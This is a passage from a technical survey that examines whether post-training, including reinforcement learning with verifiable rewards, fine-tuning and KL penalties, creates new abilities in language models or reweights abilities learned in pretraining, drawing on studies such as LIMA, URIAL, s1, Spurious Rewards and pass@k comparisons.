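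Training moves towards π* but need not reach it. A network may be unable to represent π*, and then training that pushes strongly for reward can produce a quite different distribution. Dymetman shows this with a tiny model that writes sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, but the model chooses each token based only on the one before it. At β = 0.2, the trained model put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on just one of them. The filtered base model would have given about half its probability to the other six correct sequences, which the trained model rarely produced. The same small network could have come much closer to that target, so the objective is partly responsible. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) instead trains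 directly towards the filtered distribution, using a measure of distance that can penalise missing correct answers. On a benchmark of computer-checked proofs, this method covered more problems than earlier ones.

The code may also optimise something other than the stated objective. Many RLVR runs use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which scores each attempt relative to other attempts at the same prompt. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, show that the usual way of adding the KL penalty to GRPO's loss gives a biased gradient, so training doesn't maximise J. Another common way of adding the penalty gives it a gradient of zero on average, so it doesn't hold the model near its starting point. When they trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics, the version with an unbiased gradient did better on mathematics and on science questions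 outside the training data. For an idealised GRPO with rewards of 0 and 1, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) derives a different formula, under which the success rate settles at a fixed value above the starting model's.

A larger gap comes from answers the model never samples. The formula sums over every possible answer, but training only uses the rewards of answers the model has written. If each group contains 16 attempts at a prompt, a behaviour with a 1% chance per attempt appears in about 15% of groups, while one with a one-in-a-billion chance appears in about one group in 60 million. When all the attempts in a group fail, each scores exactly the group average, and *ExTra* (2026) proves that the reward then contributes nothing to the update. The same is true when they all succeed. *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, discards such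 groups and keeps sampling until every prompt in the batch has both successes and failures. Adding this step raised its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 42% to 50%.

The probability of a rare token rises slowly, even after it leads to a success. GRPO clips its updates, so it stops raising a token's probability in a given round once that probability has grown by a set proportion, typically 20%. In one round, a token at 1% can rise to only about 1.2%, while a token at 90% can rise to 100%. *DAPO* raises the upper limit to 28% so that the probabilities of unlikely tokens can grow more in each round.

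Many RLVR runs have no KL penalty. DAPO drops it because a model that learns to reason at length has to move far from its starting point, and *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) also sets β to zero. Without the penalty, the formula no longer gives a single best distribution, because every distribution over correct answers earns the full reward. The model's final distribution then depends on where it started, which answers it happened to sample, and when training stopped.

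The evidence on dropping the penalty is mixed. *CARE-RFT* (2026) found that dropping it produced larger gains in mathematics but left the model less well calibrated and less factual. The penalty grows without limit on tokens that the starting model considers nearly impossible, which may block new ways of reasoning. In *APO* (2025), a model that reasons about images learned faster without the penalty but later got worse, and it did worse on general benchmarks throughout. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training easily collapsed without a penalty and that a β of only 0.0001 prevented this. At that value π* is practically the same as the filtered base model, so the penalty must have helped by stabilizing training rather than by changing its target. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that in training on human feedback, an explicit penalty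 often makes little difference compared with stopping at the same KL divergence.

The formula treats each prompt separately and changes only what the reward distinguishes. If the reward ignores tone, a polite correct answer and a rude one keep their relative probabilities, and answers to prompts outside the training set keep their original probabilities. A real network uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update can also change behaviour that nobody rewarded, for better or worse. For example, success on easy problems may make a first success on a harder one more likely, even if the model would almost never have sampled the correct answer at the start.

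## How much of an assistant's behaviour is already in the base model?

The best-known answer is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues proposed in *LIMA* (2023). It holds that a model learns its knowledge and abilities almost entirely in pretraining, and that alignment (their word for post-training) teaches it which of the formats in its pretraining data to use with people. On this view, the base model can already produce a helpful assistant's answers, as well as forum quarrels and exam papers, and post-training makes the assistant's answers its usual output. Zhou and colleagues drew the testable conclusion that if alignment is mostly about style, a small set of examples should be enough.

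### A thousand examples

The team fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 prompts paired with answers, about 750,000 tokens, and did no preference training. They took 750 examples from question-and-answer sites and other online communities, wrote 200 themselves and drew 50 from an existing collection of tasks. The prompts varied, but the answers shared the tone of a helpful assistant.

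Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with the leading assistants of April 2023 on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's answer at least as good in 43% of cases against GPT-4, 58% against Google's Bard, and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback. LIMA also did better than the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples of lower quality. In a separate test on a 7-billion-parameter model, more varied prompts and better answers improved results, but up to 16 times as much data from one source did not. Adding just 30 example dialogues to LIMA's training raised the share of excellent replies in conversation from 45% to 76%.

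These results mostly concern how answers read. The workers judged advice, essays and explanations, and a confident, well-organised answer can win such a comparison without being more accurate. If post-training only selects a format, a few examples should suffice, but a few examples could also suffice for other reasons. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that LIMA was less robust than commercial products. It responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent.

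### Comparing the two models token by token

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had a post-trained model answer a question, always taking its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the same question and the answer so far, and recorded how highly it ranked, by probability, the token the post-trained model had chosen.

In answers from the chat version of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, 77.7% of the tokens were also the base model's first choice, and 92.2% were among its top three. The remaining tokens mostly concerned style and caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "cannot". The two models mostly agreed on factual words, such as the name of a dog breed. They differed most at the start of an answer and less as it went on.

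The comparison understates the difference in behaviour, because at every position the base model is continuing text that the assistant wrote. If disagreements were spread evenly, a base model writing on its own would first depart from the assistant's answer after four or five tokens. Disagreements cluster at the start, so it would usually depart sooner. A single token, such as "cannot", may also determine whether the model refuses a request or carries it out.

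Lin and colleagues also tested how far a prompt could replace fine-tuning. Their method, URIAL, puts about 1,000 tokens in front of each question, containing a description of a good assistant and three example answers. GPT-4 and ChatGPT graded the answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and safety. With this prompt, the base Mistral 7B averaged 4.63, compared with 4.44 for its developer's fine-tuned version, and the base 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 averaged 4.74, compared with 4.67 for its chat version. The smaller base Llama 2 averaged 4.33, slightly below its chat version's 4.47. The smaller base model's safety score rose from 1.57 with a bare template to 4.29 with URIAL, while its chat version scored 5.00.

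So a strong base model needs little help to sound like an assistant. But the open models did much worse than OpenAI's in mathematics and code, with or without URIAL, and Lin and colleagues think models may still need further training for these tasks.

### A thousand examples of reasoning

In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) extended the hypothesis from tone to long mathematical reasoning. They fine-tuned a model on 817 problems with detailed solutions, chosen from tens of millions of candidates for their difficulty and variety. The model scored 57.1% on problems from the AIME mathematics competition and 94.8% on MATH. Earlier fine-tuned models, trained on about 100 times as many examples, had scored 6.5% and 59.2%. Ye and colleagues argue that the number of examples needed depends less on the task's difficulty than on how completely pretraining has covered the subject and how well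 the examples show the model how to use that knowledge.

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of quantity more directly. They collected 59,000 questions, had Google's Gemini write out its reasoning on each, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on different selections of them. The last row of the table is a similar-sized model that DeepSeek trained on reasoning from its R1 model.

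| Reasoning examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| 1,000 at random | 36.7% | 90.6% | 52.0% |
| 1,000 selected for quality, difficulty and variety | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| All 59,000 | 53.3% | 92.8% | 58.1% |
| 800,000 (DeepSeek) | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |

The model trained on all 59,000 examples solved only one more of the AIME test's 30 problems than the model trained on the selected thousand. An automatic grader also judged only 54% of the selected solutions to be correct. This fits the idea that the model learned to write long, self-checking attempts more than it learned mathematics. Muennighoff and colleagues lengthened the attempts further, without more training, by adding the word "Wait" when the model was about to stop, and its AIME score rose to 56.7%.

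However, their starting model had already been through post-training, and a stronger model had written the solutions. The result therefore shows that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct could easily be trained to reason at length, but not how much of that ability came from pretraining.

### Thirteen parameters

Researchers can also limit what post-training can add by limiting how much of the network it can change. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) froze all 7.6 billion weights of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Their method finds the main directions in which each weight matrix already acts, fixes some random combinations of them, and trains only how strongly to add each combination. Many layers share the same few trained numbers, and thirteen of these numbers take up 26 bytes.

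Training those 13 numbers with reinforcement learning raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 76% to 91%, while SFT on the same numbers reached 83%. Morris and colleagues suggest that SFT requires the model to absorb more information. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per attempt, while SFT pushes the model to fit every word of a demonstration, including wording irrelevant to the answer.

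An update of 208 bits can't contain much mathematics, so most of the ability it brought out must already have been in the network. The size of the gain is less certain. Another comparison in the paper uses a baseline from a different team's evaluation, in which the model scores 88.2% on GSM8K before the update, so some of the 15-point gain may come from prompts and answer formats. Harder tests give a better idea of the effect. The average score over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 trained parameters and to 55.2% when all parameters were trained, so the 13 gave about two-thirds of the full gain. Llama models needed more trained parameters than Qwen models to reach the same performance, and Morris and colleagues note that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining.

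### Random and wrong rewards

If training mostly brings out abilities the base model already has, it might work even when the reward contains no useful information. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found such a case in *Spurious Rewards*, where they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by RLVR and measured its accuracy on MATH-500. Accuracy rose by 29.1 percentage points with correct rewards, 24.1 points with rewards for answers that matched wrong labels, and 21.4 points with rewards assigned at random.

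Other models didn't respond this way. When *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment, random and wrong rewards again helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B but had little effect on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct or made it worse. The effect also depends on the task. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), such rewards helped a Llama model, but only on two types of task, Operation and Counterfactual.

A random reward carries no information about which answers are right, so something else must cause the improvement. *Spurious Rewards* points to the clipping in GRPO. Random rewards raise the probability of each answer about as often as they lower it, and without clipping these changes would cancel on average. Clipping limits probability increases more tightly for rare tokens than for common ones, which can make the model do more of what it already does often. If a common habit, such as working through a problem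 in code, also tends to give right answers, accuracy rises.

Memorization may also explain some of the gains. *Reasoning or Memorization?* reports that Qwen's official chat template sharply lowers the base model's scores, and that much of the apparent gain from training only restores the scores it gets without the template. The paper attributes the scores without the template to recall of test problems seen in pretraining. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also argues that spurious rewards shift Qwen towards retrieving stored answers.

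Memorised test problems can't be the whole explanation, because *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found gains on newly generated arithmetic problems. They applied RLVR to checkpoints from the training of OLMo 2 7B. Early in pretraining, even correct rewards barely helped. Later, correct rewards worked but random ones remained weak. Once mid-training began, some runs with random rewards also improved a great deal.

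To separate the effect of the model from that of its samples, Mao and colleagues trained two of these checkpoints on the same answers with the same random rewards. One came from the end of pretraining and the other from just 5 billion tokens into mid-training. When the answers came from the pretrained checkpoint, the mid-trained checkpoint rose from 13.5% to 80% in the best of 16 runs, while the pretrained checkpoint never got above 9.5%.

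The best run overstates what random rewards usually do. The mid-trained checkpoint gained only 4.5 points on average over those 16 runs. Since the best run gained 66.5 points, the other 15 must have averaged a gain of about 0.4. The average gain was larger, at 13.7 points, on answers that the mid-trained checkpoint had written itself. The results of random-reward training therefore depend largely on chance, and identifying the best run requires the right answers.

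A few billion tokens of selected text can change how close a base model is to solving a kind of problem, even if its score barely changes. Two OLMo checkpoints that both scored 3.5% reached 8.5% and 55% in their best RLVR runs with correct rewards. A gain from RLVR on one model family is weak evidence that the reward taught the model anything, unless a run with random rewards fails to produce a similar gain.

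### Loss of variety

Preference training also narrows the range of answers. An assistant asked for a joke several times may tell much the same one each time. The reward-tilting formula shows how a mild preference can cause this. Suppose a base model gives ten equally good jokes a probability of 10% each, and the reward model scores the most familiar one 0.5 higher than the rest. With β = 0.2, training multiplies that joke's odds against each of the others by e^2.5, or about 12, which raises its share of replies from 10% to about 57%.

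Researchers have recovered much of the lost range of answers by prompting alone, for instance by asking for several answers with a probability for each. A model that favours the most typical reply gives a typical joke when asked for one, but a list of different jokes when asked for five. The other answers had become rare as replies to the original prompt but were still easy to get with a different prompt.

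### More examples and better imitation

Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) found that scores on many tasks, including reasoning, kept rising well beyond the amount of fine-tuning that the superficial alignment hypothesis seems to allow, according to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026). If post-training only taught a format, the scores should have levelled off quickly. DeepSeek's result with 800,000 examples fits this finding, although its examples also came from a different teacher.

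This is a good objection to the claim that post-training teaches only style, but a weaker one to the claim that abilities come from pretraining, because reliability can also take many examples to learn. Small improvements in reliability at each step multiply over a long solution, so more training could raise scores greatly without teaching the model any step it couldn't already take.

Studies of imitation give the hypothesis mixed support. Lin and colleagues cite Gudibande and colleagues (2023), who trained open models on the outputs of proprietary ones such as ChatGPT. The resulting models picked up the style more readily than the accuracy, and a strong base model remained important for getting facts right. This supports the idea that knowledge comes from pretraining, but it also weakens LIMA's evidence, because it shows that a model can sound much better than it is. The reasoning models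 of 2025 also imitated stronger models, and they improved on problems with checkable answers, so imitation can pass on more than style when the base model is good enough.

### The shortest program that reaches a score

Part of the disagreement comes from loose terms such as "knowledge" and "format". Vergara-Browne and colleagues replace them with a quantity measured in bits. They define the complexity of a task at a score δ as the length of the shortest program that reaches that score:

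C(T_δ) = min { length(P) : score of P on T ≥ δ }

The conditional complexity, C(T_δ | θ), is the length of the shortest such program when it can also use a model's weights, θ, without counting them toward its length. Under the superficial alignment hypothesis, C(T_δ) is large but C(T_δ | θ) is small for many useful tasks. For example, a program that solves school mathematics problems from scratch would be very long, but one that can call a good base model might need only a short prompt.

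No procedure can compute the true minimum, so the team looked for short programs and treated their lengths as upper limits on it. Some programs contained a compressed prompt, some contained compressed training examples and fine-tuned the model on them before answering, and some contained a small set of trained weights. The earlier evidence from URIAL's prompt, LIMA's examples and a few trained parameters can therefore be compared by program length. Prompts gave the best results at the shortest lengths, training examples at middle lengths, and trained weights at the longest.

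Some of the programs were short. On GSM8K, the pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without help. A 545-byte program brought the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2%. A program of about 150 kilobytes brought it to 78.4%, and much longer programs hardly improved on that. For English-to-French translation, a 499-byte program raised the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. Following instructions took more information, and the best scores came from programs of a little over a megabyte.

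The team then compared models before and after post-training. The pretrained Olmo 3 7B needed a program of about 625 kilobytes to reach its best GSM8K score and one of about 3 megabytes to reach its best score on IFEval, which tests instruction following. After post-training, programs longer than about a kilobyte made little difference. By this measure, pretraining makes a high score possible, and post-training supplies most of what a program would otherwise have to add to reach it.

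One result fits the hypothesis less well. SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, needed a program of about 6.2 gigabytes to reach its best pretrained score on GSM8K, which was 58.4%, compared with 82.8% after post-training. The program was roughly the size of the model itself at 16 bits per weight, so it was in effect a new set of weights. A shorter or better program may exist, but for this model and task the evidence doesn't support the idea that post-training made only a superficial change.

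The measure has other limits. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that they can't estimate C(T_δ) without a model, so they can't calculate how much information about a task the weights contain. The models' post-training also included training data for both GSM8K and IFEval, which may explain some of the drop in complexity. Program length doesn't include the work of finding the program, and a 500-byte prompt can take a long search to find. There is also no principled cutoff for "short", so whether adaptation counts as superficial depends on the score required.

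### What a model represents and what it answers

A model can also hold information that its answers don't use. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested this in six base models and their post-trained versions using probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's internal activity. The models read true and false statements, some of them negated, and in every model the probes could tell almost perfectly which were true. Several base models still answered poorly when asked, and post-training largely fixed their answers.

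Probes could also tell whether a person or an AI had written a German text, but the models' answers often reversed the two, and on average post-training made the answers less sensitive to the difference. In the two models with checkpoints from each stage, this change happened during SFT, and the weights responsible were in the early layers. Post-training had therefore altered more than the last steps before an answer, even though the information was largely present from pretraining.

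Laubrock then added 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to a model's fine-tuning data. The model's judgements improved on newspaper and textbook passages but became inverted on chat messages. A probe trained on the base model's activations for news texts made the same mistake on the chats. The added examples therefore seem to have taught the model to rely on a distinction it already represented, even where that distinction gave the wrong answer.

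## Does reinforcement learning create abilities or make existing ones reliable?

RLVR can more than double the share of hard mathematics problems that a model solves on the first try. To find out where the gain comes from, researchers give the base model more attempts. If training only made correct solutions more frequent, the base model should also find them given enough samples, so its pass@k should catch up with the trained model's as k grows. If training created an ability, the base model should still fail even at the largest k researchers can test.

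Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves problem A in 2% of attempts and problem B in 1%. After training, the rates are 90% and 0.01%.

| | Problem A | Problem B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, pass@1 | 2% | 1% | 1.5% |
| Trained model, pass@1 | 90% | 0.01% | 45% |
| Base model, pass@32 | 48% | 28% | 38% |
| Trained model, pass@32 | 100% | 0.3% | 50% |
| Base model, pass@256 | 99% | 92% | 96% |
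| Trained model, pass@256 | 100% | 2.5% | 51% |

With one attempt, the trained model's average is 30 times the base model's, but with 49 or more attempts the base model's average is higher. Training made A reliable but almost eliminated B.

A base model that overtakes the trained one is more surprising than one that only catches up. At the optimum given by the exact formula for reward with a KL penalty, the trained model has a higher success rate on every problem that the base model sometimes solves, so it would never fall behind at any k. A drop like the one on problem B must come from training that departs from the formula, for example through a side effect of updates that help with problem A.

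### Base models that overtake trained ones

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, applied this test to a range of models and tasks:

| Task | Starting models | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Llama 3.1 8B; Qwen2.5 7B, 14B and 32B; Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GSM8K, MATH500, Minerva, Olympiad, AIME24, AMC23 |
| Code | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct; DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
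| Problems with images | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MathVista, MathVision |

The largest k was 128 on most of the mathematics benchmarks and 1,024 on the competition benchmarks AIME24 and AMC23. The trained models were ahead at k = 1, but the starting models overtook them, typically after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, which had especially strong AIME24 results, began up to 30 points ahead of their base models but also ended up behind. The mathematics results are the most relevant to pretraining, because the starting models for code had already been through some post-training.

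Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, on 2,000 problems from a competition-level collection called Omni-MATH, and tested it at several points:

| | Omni-MATH test, pass@1 | Omni-MATH test, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| After 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
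| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

After 150 steps, the two models were nearly tied at k = 256, with the trained one slightly ahead on MATH500. Five other reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results, with pass@256 between 67.0% and 69.7% on the Omni-MATH test. So it is well established that the base model catches up in this setting, but whether it clearly overtakes the trained model depends on how long training continues. The last 300 steps raised pass@1 by about 3 points and lowered pass@256 by more than 4.

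With 128 prompts per step, the full run went through the 2,000 training problems about 29 times, so overfitting may explain part of the decline. Overfitting can't easily explain all of it, because pass@256 also fell on the training problems, from 67.2% to 64.3%.

The trained models solved few problems that their starting models had missed. On AIME24, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In one block of coding problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed.

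Yue and colleagues then checked whether the base model would have written the trained model's solutions. On two AIME problems, the base model gave these solutions perplexities as low as those of its own most typical answers. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because perplexity is based on an average over tokens, which a few unlikely but decisive steps can leave almost unchanged. A single step that the base model would take once in a million attempts raises the perplexity of a 1,000-token solution by only 1.4%.

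A model that DeepSeek trained on reasoning generated by its stronger R1 model did better than its own base model at every k tested, so the test can detect when training expands a model's range. Yue and colleagues think RLVR stays within the base model's range because samples far from the pretrained prior are usually nonsense, so training penalises them.

### Amplifying what pretraining put there

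Qwen's developers have not disclosed all of its pretraining data, so experiments on Qwen can't show which pretraining examples a trained model draws on. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, avoided this problem by pretraining their own models, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters, on open mathematical text and up to three collections of worked solutions. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 contain solutions written as code, in recognisably different styles, and OpenMathInstruct2 contains solutions in ordinary language. The team could therefore tell which collection each answer resembled.

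They then ran reinforcement learning on GSM8K questions. In one 150-million-parameter model, 62% of answers initially resembled OpenMathInstruct1 and 28% resembled TinyGSM. Within one pass through the questions, nearly all answers resembled TinyGSM, and accuracy rose most during this switch. Over the whole run of a similar model, majority-vote accuracy over 64 answers rose by about 5 points, while pass@64 fell slightly.

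Reinforcement learning did not always favor the more accurate style. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the model started with a similar mix of styles but ended up using OpenMathInstruct1's almost exclusively. TinyGSM-style answers had been more accurate at the start, and final accuracy was lower than in the other run. Ideal reweighting would have increased the relative share of the more accurate style instead of nearly eliminating it. The outcome also varied with model size. On a mixture that led the small model to use TinyGSM's code, the billion-parameter model ended up using ordinary language, the least common of the three styles before reinforcement learning.

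These experiments show that the pretraining mixture strongly affects what reinforcement learning amplifies. They don't show that reinforcement learning only changes style, because a model pretrained on TinyGSM alone had only one style to draw on and still improved. Training on GSM8K's grade-school problems also raised scores on harder ones.

The evidence conflicts on whether a stronger KL penalty preserves variety. In Zhao's experiment, raising the penalty's weight from 0.001 to 0.01 kept pass@64 stable and left pass@1 about the same. In Yue's, adding a penalty with a weight of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much worse. Sampling the trained model at a higher temperature, so that its output was as varied as the base model's, recovered only part of what was lost.

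### What success at large k can show

Under pass@k, a correct answer counts however the model reached it. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would solve 64% of the problems at k = 1,024. Language models don't guess evenly, but a model whose mistakes are more varied will hit the right number by luck more often. This could favour base models, since reinforcement learning tends to make answers less varied.

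To test this objection, Yue and colleagues removed 12 of the 30 AIME problems because the base model could occasionally answer them without any reasoning. The curves followed the same pattern on the rest. They also read each model's solutions to the hardest problems it solved, those with a success rate below 5%. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, leaving out one unclear case for the base model. The GSM8K check is reassuring, but the AIME sample is too small to support much of a conclusion. Code provides better evidence because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests by luck, and the curves crossed there too.

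A failure at large k is also hard to interpret. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) points out that no finite number of samples can distinguish a solution with zero probability from one with a very small probability. For training, though, a small enough probability has the same effect as zero. Yue's 450-step run sampled eight answers per prompt, or about 460,000 in total. If a solution had a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing in each answer, the run would have had less than a 0.05% chance of rewarding it even once.

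A benchmark average can hide gains on some problems and losses on others. In the two-problem example, the fall from 96% to 51% doesn't describe what happened to either A or B. If the base model can already solve most of a benchmark's problems in 256 attempts, as Qwen2.5-7B can on MATH500, few problems remain on which a new ability could show up at large k.

### Learning to combine known skills

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, designed an experiment that leaves room for reinforcement learning to create a new ability. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of characters and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. If g removes vowels and f reverses a string, then g("planet") is "plnt" and f(g("planet")) is "tnlp". A model can't work out what the functions do from their names, and pretraining can't have taught it these names.

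Training had two stages. In the first, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct saw the definitions and wrote solutions to problems with a single function. The team kept the correct solutions, deleted the definitions from the prompts, and fine-tuned the model on the result, so that it had to memorise what each function does. In the second stage, the model trained on combinations of some of the functions without seeing any definitions. Yuan and colleagues tested it on combinations of the other functions:

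| Second-stage training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | under 25% | near zero |
| SFT on the model's own correct solutions to two-function problems | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on two-function problems | 64% | 27% |

On four functions, the last method raised accuracy from about 1% to 15%, although the model had never trained on more than two. The method in the second row is close to the control that Li and Liu recommend. That method's poor result suggests that seeing correct combinations was not enough, and that reinforcement learning added something in this setting.

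Yuan and colleagues also compared the models at large k. On one- and two-function problems, the gap between the first-stage model and the one trained with reinforcement learning shrank as k grew, as in Yue's results. On harder problems it widened, and with five functions it grew from 4 points at one attempt to about 25 at 1,024 attempts. Yuan and colleagues take the widening gap as clear evidence of a new skill.

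Reweighting can also make the gap widen with more attempts, so a widening gap doesn't by itself prove that training created a new ability. Suppose a base model solves a problem in 0.02% of attempts, and training multiplies the odds by 148, as the formula does when β is 0.2. The success rate rises to 2.9%, so the gap at one attempt is less than 3 points. With 1,024 attempts, the base model succeeds 19% of the time and the trained model practically always, a gap of 81 points. The base model would need about 20,000 attempts to reach 98%. The first-stage model also had some ability to begin with, since it already solved about 5% of three-function problems on the first try.

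The better evidence is that the skill generalised to combinations that were never in training. The formula for reward with a KL penalty can't explain this, because it treats each prompt separately. The model's mistakes changed as well. Before the second stage, more than half of its answers to three-function problems ignored the combination. After reinforcement learning on two-function problems, none did, and most of the remaining mistakes were slips in applying a single function.

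The skill also carried over to Countdown, a different task in which the model has to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. A model that had practised two-number Countdown problems solved about 17% of three-number ones. After reinforcement learning on string combinations alone, it solved 35%. Without the Countdown practice, the same string training did not help, so the model still needed the basic skills of the new task.

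Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, also used Countdown, to study how models build solutions. An expression such as (a + b) × (c + d) is balanced, with equal-sized parts on each side, while a − (b ÷ (c + d)) is nested on the right. During reinforcement learning, models mastered balanced expressions first and continued to struggle with those nested on the right. They also learned to solve problems with more numbers and with expression shapes that had not appeared in training. A pass@k curve would show only the change in overall success rate.

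### When combination has to be taught first

Other experiments found much less ability to combine skills. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained by reinforcement learning on two mathematical skills separately often solved over 69% of the problems testing each skill, but mostly failed on problems that needed both. Accuracy stayed near zero in most settings when a problem needed a new kind of strategy. Yuan and colleagues reply that training on separate skills does not reward a model for combining them, and their own result for single functions is consistent with this.

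Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, present a harder case for Yuan's conclusion. They used a small Qwen model and an invented arithmetic in which numbers wrap around at 11 and have scrambled names. Some problems ask for the result of a series of steps, and others give the result and ask for the starting number. SFT taught the model to work forwards through the steps, backwards from the result, or both, on problems of two to five steps. Reinforcement learning then used problems of six to nine steps:

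| Methods taught in SFT | Accuracy on 6–9 steps before | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Forwards only | 57.0% | 58.3% |
| Backwards only | 24.5% | 50.8% |
| Both | 47.0% | 95.7% |

The model that could use both methods had been choosing between them at random, and reinforcement learning trained it to use the one that suits each problem. The backwards-only model improved from 39% to 96% on problems whose answer is the starting number, and stayed at about 12% on the others. Reinforcement learning improved the methods the models already had but never produced the missing one.

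The team also tested chains of several such problems, in which each answer fed into the next. Reinforcement learning improved accuracy on chains of three to five problems when SFT had included two-problem chains, but not when it had included only separate problems. Krishnamurthy and colleagues acknowledge that this is in tension with Yuan's result.

The conflict may be due to where training started. Yuan's team began reinforcement learning on combinations of two functions, which the model sometimes got right, while Krishnamurthy's began with three to five parts. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) found the same obstacle with string functions, where accuracy stayed below 3% when reinforcement learning was applied directly to combinations of four functions. A round of SFT on worked combinations raised accuracy to 40–48%, depending on the set of functions, and reinforcement learning then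 raised it to 50–61% with half as many training tokens as the direct method.

So reinforcement learning can extend a skill in steps. Success on two functions makes a first success on three more likely, which gives the next round of training something to reward. Each step may only reinforce attempts the current model already makes, but after several steps the model can do things the original almost never did.

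The same approach seems to work on less artificial problems. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins ordinary training problems into pairs, so that solving one requires the answer to the other. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 69% on chains of three problems, compared with 40% after reinforcement learning on single problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the scores were 78% and 58%. These results compare two kinds of reinforcement learning, so they don't show what the base models could have solved at large k. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) adds that practice on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, but practice on individual skills may not be enough for combined tasks.

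### Reinforcement learning early in pretraining

The effect of reinforcement learning may also depend on the training just before it. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, a fifth of them mathematics, and saved checkpoints. From each checkpoint, they tried reinforcement learning alone, SFT on worked solutions alone, and SFT followed by reinforcement learning.

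After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, direct reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%, and also raised pass@8 and pass@32. From 10 billion tokens on, it matched the usual sequence of SFT followed by reinforcement learning, without using any worked solutions in post-training. In the usual sequence, SFT raised pass@32 substantially, and reinforcement learning then raised pass@1 while slightly lowering pass@32. Bansal and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expands what a model can do when applied directly, but only strengthens the model's existing tendencies when applied after SFT.

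This conclusion relies on measurements that stop at k = 32, which can hide a loss of ability. In the two-problem example, pass@32 rises from 38% to 50% even though the model has almost lost the ability to solve problem B, and the loss becomes visible only at larger k. The comparison also uses different starting points. Both routes ended with similar pass@32, so much of the difference arises because SFT had already produced the gain that direct reinforcement learning produces later. The checkpoints needed eight worked examples in the prompt, while the trained models had none, so some of the improvement may come from learning the answer format. Some runs from the earliest checkpoints also failed to improve, and the reported results exclude them.

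The mathematics models in Yue's experiments also went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, and their base models still overtook them, so skipping SFT is not enough to prevent narrowing. A plausible reason is that Qwen's pretraining had already covered this kind of problem thoroughly and taught much of what SFT would have. Zhao's mixtures certainly covered it thoroughly, with millions of worked solutions. Bansal's early checkpoints had been trained on far less mathematics and had more left to learn.

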